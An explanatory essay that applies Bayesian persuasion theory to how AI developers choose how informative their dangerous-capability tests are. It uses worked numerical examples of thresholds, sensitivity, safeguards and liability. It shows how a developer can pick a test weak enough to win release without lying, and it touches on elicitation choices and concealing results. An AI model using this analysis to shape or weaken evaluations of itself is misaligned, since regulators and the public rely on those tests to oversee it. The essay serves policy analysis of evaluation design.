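# How informative a safety test will a developer choose? Bayesian persuasion, minimum test standards and AI capability assessments

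## What does it mean to choose how informative a test is?

An AI developer has trained a model and must assess, before releasing it, whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. The assessment can take two days or two months. In two days, a small team can ask the model a few hundred exam questions and score the answers. In two months, the same team can write realistic planning tasks, connect the model to software tools, let it retry after failures and train it further on the subject. If the model has the dangerous ability, the longer assessment is more likely to find it. The developer chooses between the two assessments before anyone has seen a result, and a regulator or the public then has to act on the result.

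Economists study such choices under the names Bayesian persuasion and information design. In their models, a sender designs the test and a receiver acts on its result. The receiver knows how the test works and draws the correct statistical conclusion from the result. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information, rather than by paying or threatening people. Kamenica's examples include a prosecutor who decides which forensic tests to order and a school that decides how finely to grade.

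### What goes into a dangerous-capability assessment

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) notes that leading AI companies have promised to test for dangerous capabilities, both in their own safety policies and in voluntary commitments to the White House, and that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI relies on the same kind of test. Since no company can try out the feared event itself, evaluators use proxy tasks. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure, in which evaluators work out how the model could cause harm, design tasks that estimate its ability to do so, try to get the model to perform them, and hold back the release if it can. If it fails, they conclude that it probably lacks the dangerous ability, an inference that needs care.

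Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, start a step earlier, with the decision that the test is meant to inform. In their running example, an official must decide whether to allow a system that might help software developers attack critical infrastructure from the inside. They narrow that worry to one ability, moving through a computer network while running malicious code, and then set a threshold for it. They consider the system dangerous if its code does this and causes damage 10% of the time.

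At each step, somebody makes a choice that raises or lowers the test's sensitivity, which is the probability that it detects a dangerous capability if the model has one. The first choice is which tasks to use. A proxy task supports a clean result (one that reports no dangerous capability) only if a model that fails the proxy would also fail the real task. In an example from Gekker and colleagues, evaluators who cut the model off from the internet for safety may miss what an attacker with an ordinary connection could do with it.

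How informative a test is also depends on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Barnett and Thiergart warn that poor elicitation leads evaluators to believe falsely that a system cannot do a task. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the research organisation METR found that on certain tasks, differences in elicitation changed measured capability much more than differences between model versions did. The paper describes a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation as "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

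The best quantitative evidence is on the computing budget. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran frontier models with budgets from low to very high, counted in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from 2026, reports that the models solved around 8% of its narrow hacking tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the length of hacking task that the strongest models could complete with 80% reliability from roughly 2 hours of human work to 14. Two assessments could therefore give quite different results for the same model without either containing an error. More computing does not always help. On a set of healthcare questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. In separate work on hacking tasks, AISI found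 that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each equal increase in a test's sensitivity costs more than the last.

When a system attempts a task several times, the tester must also choose whether to report the average attempt or the best one. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that when the aim is to find the limit of what a system can do, testers should report the best attempt and even let a person step in if an agent gets stuck on something unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA.

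A developer can also choose whether to test the release version of a model, which refuses many dangerous requests, or a version without safety training. McCaslin and colleagues point out that companies which report only results with safeguards on make their models look less dangerous than they might be once users get around the safeguards. Someone must also decide which score counts as alarming. Gekker and colleagues describe a model that completes 90% of a procedure correctly but fails at the last step. Under pass-or-fail scoring it gets zero, though the 90% might be enough for a human attacker who can finish the job.

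*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests generally cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. In the terms used here, no available test has a sensitivity of 100%.

### From a test result to a probability

A test, or experiment, is a procedure whose result depends, with known probabilities, on an unknown fact, here whether the model is dangerous. Besides its sensitivity, a test has a false-alarm rate, the probability that it indicates danger when the model is safe. False alarms happen. For example, a model may pass a task because the solution was in its training data, as Gekker and colleagues describe, but be unable to do comparable new tasks.

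The probability of danger before the result is the prior, and the probability after it is the posterior. Bayes' rule connects them. With prior p, sensitivity s and false-alarm rate f, the posterior after a clean result is

(1 − s)p / [(1 − s)p + (1 − f)(1 − p)].

The numerator is the chance that the model is dangerous and the test misses the danger. The denominator is the chance of a clean result for any reason.

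Suppose, using invented figures, that the developer and regulator both start with a 20% prior probability that the model is dangerous. The two-month test has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 15%, and the two-day test has a sensitivity of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Among 1,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous and 800 safe, and the tests would give the following results.

| | Two-month test | Two-day test |
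|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models with an alarm | 180 | 120 |
| Dangerous models with a clean result | 20 | 80 |
| Safe models with an alarm | 120 | 80 |
| Safe models with a clean result | 680 | 720 |
| Probability of danger after a clean result | 20/700, or 2.9% | 80/800, or 10% |
| Probability of danger after an alarm | 180/300, or 60% | 120/200, or 60% |

A model that passed its safety test thus has a 2.9% chance of being dangerous in one case and a 10% chance in the other. A reader who does not know which test the developer ran cannot tell which figure applies.

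### When one test is more informative than another

The two-month test is more informative than the two-day test in an exact sense that goes back to the statistician David Blackwell's work in the early 1950s. Suppose that whenever the two-month test gives an alarm, we roll a die and record "clean" instead if it lands on one or two. Two thirds of the alarms remain, so sensitivity falls from 90% to 60% and the false-alarm rate from 15% to 10%, the same as in the two-day test. Economists call the altered test a garbling of the original. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021) explains that one test is a garbling of another if one can replicate it by "adding noise" to the other's result.

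By Blackwell's theorem, test A is at least as useful as test B to every decision-maker, whatever the decision and the prior, if and only if B is a garbling of A. The "if" direction holds because anyone who has the result of the two-month test can roll the die and obtain the two-day result, so having the two-month result instead can never leave them worse off. The converse, which is harder to prove, rules out any other notion of "better for everyone".

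"At least as useful" allows for ties. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) compares one run of a test that is right 75% of the time with two independent runs of it. Two runs are more informative, since one can always ignore the second. Yet someone who starts at even odds and only has to guess which of two states is true will be right 75% of the time with either. The second run either confirms the first guess or returns the odds to even, so it gives no reason to change the guess. It helps someone who needs more certainty before acting, because two agreeing results raise the probability to 90%.

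Many pairs of tests have no ranking. Suppose the developer keeps the two-month tasks but raises the alarm threshold, so that only a model that completes the whole chain of steps unaided sets off an alarm. Suppose also that this strict scoring has a sensitivity of 50% and no false alarms. An alarm now proves danger, while a clean result leaves 100 dangerous models among 900, or 11.1%. The strict scoring is therefore useless to a regulator who permits release only when the probability of danger is 10% or less, whereas the original scoring does help this regulator. An official who may order the developer to destroy a model, but only when at least 90% sure that it is dangerous, has the opposite preference, because an alarm makes danger certain under the strict scoring but only 60% likely under the original. As *Lower Bounds for Prior Independent Algorithms* (2021) explains, if two decision-makers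 strictly rank two tests in opposite ways, neither test can be a garbling of the other.

Blackwell's order often cannot rank two tests, so *Weighted Garbling* (2024), which calls the order "quite demanding", proposes a looser one. In AI assessments, a developer can truthfully defend a high cut-off for raising an alarm as a protection against false alarms, even when it deprives the regulator of exactly the information needed for a release decision. A partial remedy is for the developer to report the underlying scores instead of only the verdict. This report is at least as informative as a verdict under either cut-off, because anyone can apply either cut-off to the scores.

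### Weak design, concealment and falsification

People who distrust a safety claim tend to mix up three suspicions. The developer may have designed a weak test and reported its result honestly, run a good test and hidden the result, or faked the result. McCaslin and colleagues cite industrial cases that roughly match these. The tobacco industry used methodologically flawed research to promote smoking as safe for decades. Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests on its diesel cars.

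Concealing results and designing a weak test are easy to confuse because they can produce the same probabilities. If the developer runs the two-month test and suppresses one alarm in three at random, a regulator who knows this faces the probabilities of the two-day test. *Information Design in Cheap Talk* (2022) proves a general version for a sender who designs the test, sees the result privately and then decides what to report. Whenever the sender hides information by reporting vaguely, a coarser test with a truthful report would have led to the same outcome.

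Reporting a short test honestly and concealing a bad result differ in what the developer knows afterwards. After an honest two-day test with a clean result, the developer knows no more than the regulator. A developer that suppresses an alarm has reason to think the model is 60% likely to be dangerous and releases it anyway, which most people would judge far more harshly. Concealment also gives the developer more freedom, because it can decide what to disclose after seeing each result. In the model of *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), the sender runs several tests and discloses only some of them, and the receiver does not learn how many were run.

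The remedies also differ. Penalties for fraud deal with faked results, and a duty to report everything deals with hidden ones. Neither addresses an honest report of a test that was unlikely to find anything. McCaslin and colleagues propose a checklist for company reports that covers the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, the elicitation methods, the number of runs and the results that would rule a capability in or out. They are careful to say that it grades the reporting, not the quality of the tests, though a reader with those details could at least see that a test was weak. A weak test doesn't prove bad faith, since testers work to commercial schedules and large amounts of computing are expensive.

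### The order of moves

The basic model sets aside concealment and falsification to study test design alone. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, assume that the sender (here, the developer) "cannot distort or conceal information" once the result exists. The developer picks a test without knowing whether the AI model is dangerous. The regulator sees both the chosen test and its result, updates its prior by Bayes' rule, and permits or refuses release. The paper gives drug trials as a real example, because companies must submit a trial's design to the American drug regulator before they gather any data.

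A developer that must choose its test blind and report the result honestly can still influence the regulator by choosing how informative the test is. It cannot steer the result, however, and Bayes' rule requires the regulator's posterior to equal its prior on average, so no honest test can make the model look safer on average than the regulator already believed. The two-month test leaves the posterior at 2.9% in 70% of cases and 60% in the other 30%, which averages to the prior of 20%. The two-day test leaves it at 10% in 80% of cases and 60% in the other 20%, which also averages to 20%.

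But Bayes' rule fixes only the average of the probabilities the regulator might hold after the test, and the regulator's decision depends on the one it actually reaches. It permits release if the probability of danger is 10% or below. Without a test, the probability stays at 20% and the regulator always refuses. The developer gets its release 70% of the time with the two-month test and 80% of the time with the two-day test, because a clean result on the weaker test still lowers the probability to 10%, which just meets the threshold. The developer gains those ten percentage points without lying, even though the regulator knows exactly how weak the test is. Of every 1,000 such models, 80 dangerous ones reach the public under the two-day test, compared with 20 under the two-month test.

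The argument so far seems to assume that a developer could find out the truth if it wished, which the Singapore document denies. Kamenica and Gentzkow answer that the unknown fact can be redefined as whatever the most informative feasible test would show. The developer then chooses how much of the obtainable information to garble. This is mathematically sound but incomplete for AI, because the public cares whether the model is dangerous, not only what the best test available at the time would have found.

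## How informative a test does a developer choose when everyone can see it?

A developer with only two tests to choose from preferred the two-day test, because a clean result on it was just strong enough to win release. Kamenica and Gentzkow ask which test such a developer would choose if it could choose any. The regulator still sees how good the chosen test is and cannot commit beforehand to a stricter rule.

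### Choosing a spread of posteriors

In the model's general form, the receiver takes an action a, which gives the receiver a payoff of u(a, ω) and the sender a payoff of v(a, ω), where ω is the unknown state of the world. Both start from the same prior, μ₀. A test π gives the result s in state ω with probability π(s | ω). The receiver takes the action with the highest expected payoff given its posterior, μ, and if two actions tie, it takes the one the sender prefers. The sender anticipates this and picks the test that maximizes its own expected payoff.

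There are infinitely many possible tests, so no one can check them one by one. Kamenica and Gentzkow simplify the search in two steps. First, they observe that the test affects the sender's expected payoff only through the receiver's posterior, μ, because the posterior determines the receiver's action. They write this payoff as v̂(μ).

They then ask which posteriors a test can produce. If τ(μ) is the probability that the test leads to posterior μ, the rule that posteriors average to the prior becomes

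Σ τ(μ) μ = μ₀,

and the paper calls any spread of posteriors that satisfies it Bayes plausible. Its key result is that Bayes' rule imposes no other restriction: for every Bayes-plausible spread, some test produces it. The recipe for a test whose result s leads to the posterior μₛ is

π(s | ω) = μₛ(ω) τ(μₛ) / μ₀(ω).

The sender can therefore choose the spread of posteriors directly and build the test afterwards.

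We can find the sender's best test by plotting v̂ on the vertical axis against the posterior on the horizontal axis. A test with two possible results gives two points on this graph. At the prior, the height of the straight line between them is the sender's average payoff from that test, because the weights that average the two posteriors to the prior also average the two payoffs. The best test is the one whose line is highest at the prior.

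If we do this for every possible prior, the highest attainable points form the concave envelope of v̂, which is the smallest concave function that is never below v̂. (A function is concave if a straight line between two points of its graph never rises above the graph.) The best payoff the sender can get is the envelope's height at μ₀, so the sender gains from testing exactly when the envelope is above v̂ there. If v̂ is itself concave, no test beats saying nothing. A perfect test is best when v̂ is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points of its graph never falls below the graph.

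Economists call the method concavification. Kamenica traces it to Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, who worked for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in the 1960s. The worry then was that American negotiating tactics might show the Russians what was in the American arsenal.

The paper's example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely, and both the prosecutor and the judge initially believe it is 30% likely. With no investigation, the judge always acquits. With a perfect investigation, the judge convicts only the 30% of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor's best investigation implicates every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones, so an implicated defendant is 50% likely to be guilty. The judge therefore convicts 60% of the time, despite knowing that 70% of defendants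 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

### A developer facing a 10% threshold

In this example, the sender is an AI developer that wants its model released even if it is dangerous. The developer and the regulator both put the prior probability of danger at 30%, and the regulator permits release if the posterior is 10% or less. Tests cost nothing. The developer's payoff v̂ is 1 for posteriors up to 10% and 0 above that.

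A perfect test corresponds to the line from (0%, 1) to (100%, 0), which has a height of 70% at the prior. The developer can do better by moving the left end of the line along the top step to 10%, where the step ends. The line from (10%, 1) to (100%, 0) has a height of 70/90, or 77.8%, at the prior, and no other line is higher there.

To build the test, the developer needs a clean result to leave the probability of danger at exactly 10%. Write p for the prior, t for the regulator's threshold and s for sensitivity. With no false alarms, every safe model gets a clean result, and so does a share 1 − s of the dangerous ones. Setting the posterior equal to the threshold gives

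(1 − s)p / [(1 − s)p + (1 − p)] = t, so s = (p − t) / [p(1 − t)].

Here s = (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.30 × 0.90), or 74%. The probability of release is (1 − p)/(1 − t), which gives the 77.8% we read off the graph.

An example with 900 such models, 270 of them dangerous and 630 safe, shows who gains. A threshold of 10% implies that releasing one dangerous model is as bad as releasing nine safe ones is good. The regulator's decisions can therefore be scored as +1 for each safe release, −9 for each dangerous release and 0 for each refusal.

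| | No test | Developer's test (74%) | Perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe models released | 0 | 630 | 630 |
| Dangerous models released | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| Share of all models released | 0% | 77.8% | 70% |
| Net value to the regulator | 0 | 630 − 9 × 70 = 0 | 630 |

The developer's test catches 200 of the 270 dangerous models, but on average the regulator does no better than if it had refused every model, because each clean result leaves it exactly indifferent between permitting and refusing. The developer gets 70 more releases than a perfect test would have given it. All 70 are dangerous models, and they make up 7.8% of all the models tested.

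The zero in the table is correct only if the threshold matches the real stakes. If a dangerous release does twenty times as much harm as a safe release does good, a regulator that keeps the 10% threshold loses 770 units compared with refusing everyone. In that case the public would be better off if the developer had no test to offer.

A developer that expects the regulator to run its own check may be able to cancel the benefit by making its test less sensitive. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that a judge who is exactly indifferent would benefit from even a little more evidence. Suppose the regulator runs a free check on every model with a clean result, and the check catches 20% of the dangerous models that the developer missed. If the developer kept its test at 74% sensitivity, the check would catch 14 of the 70 missed models, and the regulator would be better off. But a developer that expects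 the check can lower its test's sensitivity to 68%. It then misses about 88 dangerous models, the regulator catches about 18 of them, and 70 reach the public, as many as without the check. Kamenica reports a finding by Matyskova (2018) that when follow-up checks cost the receiver something, the threat of them never helps the sender and can leave the receiver either better or worse off.

### A regulator that already expects the model to be safe

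If the prior is 5% and everything else stays the same, the regulator permits release without any test, which is the best outcome for the developer. A test couldn't improve on that outcome and might prevent it, as a perfect test would 5% of the time. The developer might agree to a test so weak that even an alarm left the probability of danger below 10%, but that test could never change the decision. So the developer prefers no test, and 45 dangerous models out of every 900 reach the public.

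On the graph, the envelope and v̂ coincide at every prior up to 10%. Above that, the developer chooses a more sensitive test the more suspicious the regulator is. The formula gives a sensitivity of 37% at a prior of 15%, 89% at 50% and almost 99% at 90%. The share of all models that are both dangerous and released is largest when the prior is exactly at the threshold, where the developer does no testing. That share is 10% at the threshold, compared with 7.8% at a prior of 30%.

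If the public already believes that a type of model is probably safe, a developer that only wants to release its model has no reason to test it. We therefore can't expect such developers to test hardest where the public is least worried.

### Why the developer avoids false alarms

The developer's chosen test misses a quarter of the dangerous models but never flags a safe one. A false alarm would block the release of a safe model and also reduce the number of dangerous models the developer could release, because the regulator tolerates only one dangerous model for every nine safe ones among the clean results. For every nine safe models flagged, the test must catch one more dangerous model to keep the probability of danger after a clean result at 10%. With a false-alarm rate of 15%, the developer could release at most 595 of 900 models, or 66%, which is fewer than with a perfect test.

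Kamenica and Gentzkow prove in general that whenever an optimal test leads the receiver to take the sender's least favourite action, the receiver is certain that this action is right. So an alarm on the developer's test is proof of danger. The developer also has no use for a second test, because it can already release after a clean result, and no further honest test could help after an alarm.

They also show that an optimal test gives the receiver just enough evidence to take the action the sender wants. If clean results left the probability of danger at 6%, the developer could let the test pass a few more of the dangerous models and still get its release. For the same reason, the developer loses nothing by reporting a bare verdict. In the model, a test never needs more results than the receiver has actions, so "clean" and "alarm" are enough. Detailed scores might show that some clean results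 mean a 5% chance of danger and others 15%, and the regulator would then refuse the second group. If the developer reports only "clean" for both groups, the regulator releases both.

Real tests raise false alarms, and trying to remove them is usually good practice. The model gives a reason to look at which errors a developer works hardest to remove. A developer that spends heavily on ruling out false alarms and little on finding missed capabilities is doing what the model predicts, although a careful scientist with a limited budget might do the same.

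### When the developer does not know the threshold

So far we have assumed that the developer knows exactly how much evidence the regulator wants. Kamenica and Gentzkow handle uncertainty about this by averaging v̂ over the receiver's possible preferences. The method still works, but the sharp step in v̂ becomes more gradual, and the optimal test no longer necessarily leaves the receiver indifferent.

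Suppose the regulator's threshold is probably 10% but might be 5%. If the developer keeps its test at 74% sensitivity, it gets release 77.8% of the time when the threshold is 10% and never when it is 5%. If it raises sensitivity to 88%, a clean result satisfies either threshold, and it gets release 73.7% of the time in both cases. Raising sensitivity lowers the chance of release by only about four percentage points when the threshold is 10%, so it is the better option once the chance of the stricter threshold exceeds about 5%.

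The regulator benefits from this caution. If its true threshold is 10%, it gains 332 units per 900 models from the 88% test, compared with nothing from the 74% test and 630 from a perfect one.

The developer is reluctant to gamble on the regulator being lenient. If the regulator's threshold might be a lenient 20% instead of a strict 10%, a test with a sensitivity of 42% would lead to release 87.5% of the time under the lenient threshold and never under the strict one. The developer should choose that test only if it is at least 89% sure that the regulator is lenient. So a regulator can gain from being a little unpredictable, though how much it gains depends on which thresholds the developer thinks possible.

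A developer may gain nothing by asking the regulator how strict it is and tailoring the test to the answer. *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues, 2017) studies a receiver who chooses between two actions and has private information about its own preferences. In the class of problems the paper analyses, a single test offered to everyone achieves whatever a tailored set of tests could.

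Kosterina (2022), in *Persuasion with unknown beliefs*, examines a more cautious sender, who does not know the receiver's prior and judges every test by the prior that would be worst for the sender. Kosterina's example is a drug company designing a safety experiment without knowing what the American drug regulator already believes. In our example, a developer that knew only that the regulator's prior lay between 30% and 40% would design its test for a prior of 40% and choose a sensitivity of 83%.

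### When tests cost money

Suppose that a release is worth $100 million to the developer and that more sensitive tests cost more. The developer has no reason to buy a test with a sensitivity below 74%, because such a test never leads to release. It buys the 74% test if that costs less than $77.8 million, the average value of the releases it brings, and otherwise buys no test and accepts refusal. A rise in costs therefore doesn't change the developer's choice until the 74% test costs more than it is worth.

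The answer differs if certainty is expensive. In *Costly Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013) assume that a test costs more the more it reduces uncertainty on average, with uncertainty measured by entropy, the standard measure in information theory. In their prosecutor example, a moderate cost lowers the conviction rate from 60% to 43%. The best investigation now clears 28% of guilty defendants by mistake, where the free one cleared none, because definitive proof of innocence is too expensive to be worth having. Clearing a guilty defendant is to the prosecutor what a false alarm is to the developer, an unfavourable result when the truth was favourable. Cost is therefore one reason why a developer with every incentive to avoid false alarms might accept some. It would have to pay staff to establish that each alarm was real, for instance by checking that the model had not seen the answer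 in training.

If investigations are expensive enough, the prosecutor conducts none. In this example, the prosecutor always chooses a more informative investigation when the cost falls, but the judge never benefits because the prosecutor still stops where the judge is indifferent. Gentzkow and Kamenica show that this does not hold in general by constructing a case in which higher costs make the receiver better off. Their method also works only for a particular kind of cost function. It cannot handle one reasonable function they mention, in which cost is the sum of the test's accuracy rates in the two states. Nobody knows whether the cost of computing and staff time in an AI assessment behaves like entropy.

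### When the two sides start from different priors

Developers are often more confident than regulators that their models are safe. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, analyse a sender and a receiver who have different priors, know each other's priors and have no private information. The two agree on the probability of each test result given the true state.

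Under these conditions, anyone who knows the two priors and one side's posterior can work out the other side's posterior without knowing which test was run. With two states, the ratio between the two sides' odds never changes. If the developer's prior is 5% and the regulator's is 30%, any test result that lowers the regulator's belief to 10% lowers the developer's to 1.3%. Alonso and Câmara conclude that disagreement gives the sender no new ways to persuade, and that concavification still works once we express both sides' beliefs in terms of one side's.

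Disagreement changes how likely the developer thinks each test result is. The developer with the 5% prior still chooses a sensitivity of 74%, because it has to convince the regulator. But it expects to win release 96.3% of the time with that test and 95% of the time with a perfect one. The weaker test raises its expected chance of release by only 1.3 percentage points, compared with 7.8 for a developer that shares the regulator's prior. A developer that sincerely believes its model is safe therefore expects a strong test to reduce its chance of release only slightly, and a modest reward for thoroughness could be enough to make it choose one.

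If the priors are swapped, the regulator thinks danger is 5% likely and the developer thinks it is 30% likely. The regulator then permits release by default, so a developer that cares only about release again prefers no test, even though it is more worried than the regulator.

This last result depends on the regulator having only two choices. Alonso and Câmara show that if there are at least three possible states and the receiver responds smoothly to the expected value of the state, the sender gains from some test for almost every pair of priors. That includes cases where the receiver is already more favourable than the sender thinks justified.

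In their example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a new project, whose benefit may be 1, 1.5 or 2. The bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects. The politician gives the three values probabilities of 85%, 10% and 5%, for an average of 1.1. The bureaucrat gives them 10%, 40% and 50%, for an average of 1.7. The politician therefore thinks a full investigation would probably lower the bureaucrat's effort. The best pilot study for the politician reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. Effort falls to 1.5 if it is and rises to 1.83 if it is not. The politician thinks the rise is 90% likely and so expects an average effort of 1.8. The bureaucrat thinks it is only 60% likely and expects average effort to stay at 1.7.

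A regulator who only permits or refuses a release does not adjust its response gradually, so a developer whose release is already assured cannot use this trick. The developer might be able to if the regulator decided how many safeguards to require based on the harm it expected. It could then look for a test that distinguished some levels of danger but not others, so that the results it thought most likely were also the ones that most reassured the regulator.

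## When does an AI developer gain from a weak test, and when from a strong one?

The developer in the running example chose a sensitivity of 74% because a weaker test would never have led the regulator to permit release, and a stronger one would have made release less likely. This choice depends on what the developer wants, what it already knows and what happens if it runs no test. Economists have worked out the effects of these conditions mostly for other sellers, such as drug companies and landowners. Applying their results to AI developers is an inference, and the figures below are invented. Unless noted otherwise, the prior probability of danger is 30%, the regulator permits release when it puts that probability at 10% or below, a release is worth $100 million to the developer, and tests cost nothing.

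### What happens without a test

Some rules forbid release until a test shows that danger is unlikely, and others allow it until a test shows that danger is likely. Suppose the developer can choose only between the two-day test (sensitivity 60%, false-alarm rate 10%) and the two-month test (90% and 15%). A clean result leaves the probability of danger at 16% after the two-day test and 4.8% after the two-month test, while an alarm on either raises it to 72%. Suppose also that one regulator permits release only if this probability is 10% or below, and another blocks release only if it is above 50%.

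| Chance of release | No test | Two-day test | Two-month test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator permits only at 10% or below | 0% | 0% | 62.5% |
| Regulator blocks only above 50% | 100% | 75% | 62.5% |

The two-month test gives the same chance of release under both rules, but it is the developer's best option under the first rule and its worst under the second. Out of 900 models, 270 are dangerous. Under the first rule, 27 of these reach the public. Under the second, the developer runs no test and all 270 reach the public.

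It is also possible that nobody acts on the results. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay from the period of OpenAI's o1 model, Leicht observed that no jurisdiction then required a new model to achieve specific test results before release. If worrying results have no consequences, a strong test doesn't prevent any releases, so a developer may publish those results quite freely, though Leicht fears that this gets everyone used to ignoring them. But if officials start to act on test results, they also give developers a reason to weaken the tests.

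### Accepting safeguards instead of testing

A developer that cannot easily show its model is safe may be able to treat it as dangerous and release it with safeguards, such as filters on its answers and tighter security. AI developers have classified models this way as a precaution. K denotes the cost of the safeguards to the developer, including the cost of annoying customers.

Suppose the regulator accepts any model with safeguards, and lets the developer drop them if the probability of danger is 10% or less. The developer's best test produces a clean result 77.8% of the time, so it saves the developer 77.8% of the safeguards' cost on average. The developer runs the test only if it costs less than this saving, so cheaper safeguards give it less reason to find out whether they are necessary. If the safeguards cost $10 million, the test is worth at most $7.8 million, compared with $77.8 million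 when the alternative was no release. A two-month delay also counts towards the test's cost, since a developer that accepts the safeguards can start selling at once.

Using safeguards without testing can be good for the public. If the safeguards prevent 80% of the harm, releasing all 270 dangerous models with them does as much harm as releasing 54 without. If the developer tests instead, it releases 70 dangerous models without safeguards and the other 200 with them, which does as much harm as releasing 110 without. The gap is smaller if the regulator would refuse any model that the test had proved dangerous. Skipping the test then does less harm only if the safeguards prevent more than 74% of the harm, which is the share of dangerous models the test would have caught (200 of 270).

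The drawback is that 630 of the 900 models carry safeguards they don't need, and nobody knows whether a particular model is one that the safeguards can handle or one that should not be released at all.

### Several levels of safeguards

Suppose the regulator now has three responses. It permits unrestricted release when the probability of danger is at most 10%, requires safeguards between 10% and 50%, and refuses release above 50%. A release with safeguards is worth $80 million to the developer.

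The payoff graph now has three steps, so the developer has two edges to aim for instead of one. Without a test, it gets $80 million. With the 74% test, it gets $77.8 million on average, because an alarm proves danger and leads to refusal. The developer's best test gets it $90 million on average by leaving the regulator's posterior at 10% half of the time and at 50% the other half. That test must catch 83% of dangerous models and raise false alarms on 36% of safe ones.

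With a single threshold, the developer avoided false alarms because each one blocked a release, but here it benefits from them because they keep an alarm from proving that a model is dangerous. Half of the models that set off the alarm are safe, so the regulator requires safeguards and never refuses a release. Among 900 models, 45 dangerous ones are released without safeguards and 225 with them. A developer that keeps reporting signs of concern that never amount to a finding may simply have an imprecise test, but it may also have chosen one because this rule rewards imprecision.

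The possibility of refusal also makes testing less attractive. If safeguards cost $20 million, the best test gains the developer half of that cost, instead of the 77.8% it would gain if safeguards were the worst outcome. If a release with safeguards were worth less than about $56 million, the developer would go back to the 74% test and risk refusal.

The developer of a more worrying model aims for a different threshold. At a prior of 60%, a developer facing only the 10% threshold would need a test with a sensitivity of 93%. If the regulator also allows release with safeguards up to 50%, the developer can aim for that threshold instead, and a sensitivity of 33% is enough. A middle level therefore lets the developer of a probably dangerous model use a much weaker test. The safeguards at that level need to be good, because a test with 33% sensitivity misses two-thirds of dangerous models.

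### When the developer already has a good idea of the answer

The analysis so far assumes that the developer knows no more than the regulator before the test. In practice, the developer's staff have watched the model throughout training and may have used it for months. Suppose two thirds of developers have private reasons to put the probability of danger at 5%, and the other third put it at 80%. The average is still 30%, and the regulator cannot tell the two groups apart.

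With the 74% test, confident developers are allowed to release 96% of the time and worried ones 41%. A perfect test lowers these rates to 95% and 20%, a drop of about one percentage point for confident developers and 21 for worried ones.

Confident developers therefore need only a small reward to choose the perfect test. If passing the perfect test brings in another $5 million, perhaps from cautious customers, a confident developer earns $99.8 million on average with that test and $96.3 million with the weaker one. A worried developer prefers the weaker test because it would earn $40.7 million with that test and $21 million with the perfect one.

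Only worried developers prefer the 74% test, so choosing it reveals that they are worried. Once the regulator realises this, it puts the probability of danger at 51% even after a clean result, and refuses release. Worried developers must raise the test's sensitivity to 97% to win any releases, and they then win them 22% of the time.

According to Stahl and Strausz (2017), certification works as a signal when the seller requests it. Gill and Sgroi (2011), in *The Optimal Choice of Pre-Launch Reviewer*, study a firm that can put a new product through a public test of varying toughness. Passing a tough test greatly raises consumers' opinion of the product, and a firm that can change its price afterwards suffers less from failing.

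A developer can use a test as a signal only if its audience can see the test. Wong, Yang and Zhukov (2024), in *Optimal Disclosure Mandate in Supply Chains*, model a firm that investigates the social and environmental harm done by its supplier. If the firm already knows the truth but lacks proof, the public learns most when the law makes the firm disclose both how hard it investigated and what it found. Effort can't signal anything if the public can't see it, and if firms may hide their evidence, a firm with a bad supplier can investigate just as visibly as one with a good supplier and keep quiet about the result.

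If AI developers resemble this firm, turning down a hard but affordable test is mild evidence that the model is less safe. The inference is weak for any single company, because it may just be short of time.

### Audiences that want a dangerous capability

A model that can find flaws in software may worry an official and attract a security company. Leicht argues that dramatic capability results suit developers, because they win press coverage and support claims to be close to human-level AI. Developers can encourage such results through the access they give outside testers and what they feature in the safety reports published with their models. Leicht gives no data on how often this happens.

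An audience affects the developer's choice of test when its reaction jumps at some point, as newspapers' does when a result becomes striking enough for a headline. If investors instead value the company in proportion to the probability that its model has the capability, they don't affect the choice. The company's average valuation is the same whatever test it runs, because investors' posterior probabilities average to their prior.

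If a result that leaves the capability at least 50% likely earns the developer $20 million in publicity, and officials don't act on it, the developer is in the position of Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor. Its best test catches every model with the capability, raises many false alarms and earns the publicity 60% of the time. If the regulator's 10% threshold also applies, the developer returns to the 74% test unless the publicity is worth more than the release.

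A company can also try to please both audiences by running separate tests. It can give the model every tool and plenty of computing power on a benchmark for customers, and much less on a related danger test. Outsiders can look for this by comparing the elicitation used in the two tests.

### When the developer needs the truth for itself

Suppose a dangerous release does $900 million of harm, nine times what a safe release is worth. If the victims have a one in ten chance of making the developer pay, it expects to pay $90 million for each dangerous model it releases. That is less than the $100 million it earns from the release, so it stays at 74%. If the chance is one in five, the expected payment is $180 million and the developer wants the most sensitive test it can get. Expected liability below the value of a release lowers the developer's profits without changing its test.

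The same holds if the developer needs nobody's permission. With an expected bill of $180 million, releasing an untested model is worth $46 million on average, while running a perfect test and withholding the dangerous models is worth $70 million, so the test is worth $24 million. With an expected bill of $90 million, the test is worth nothing, because the developer would release the model even if it knew the model was dangerous.

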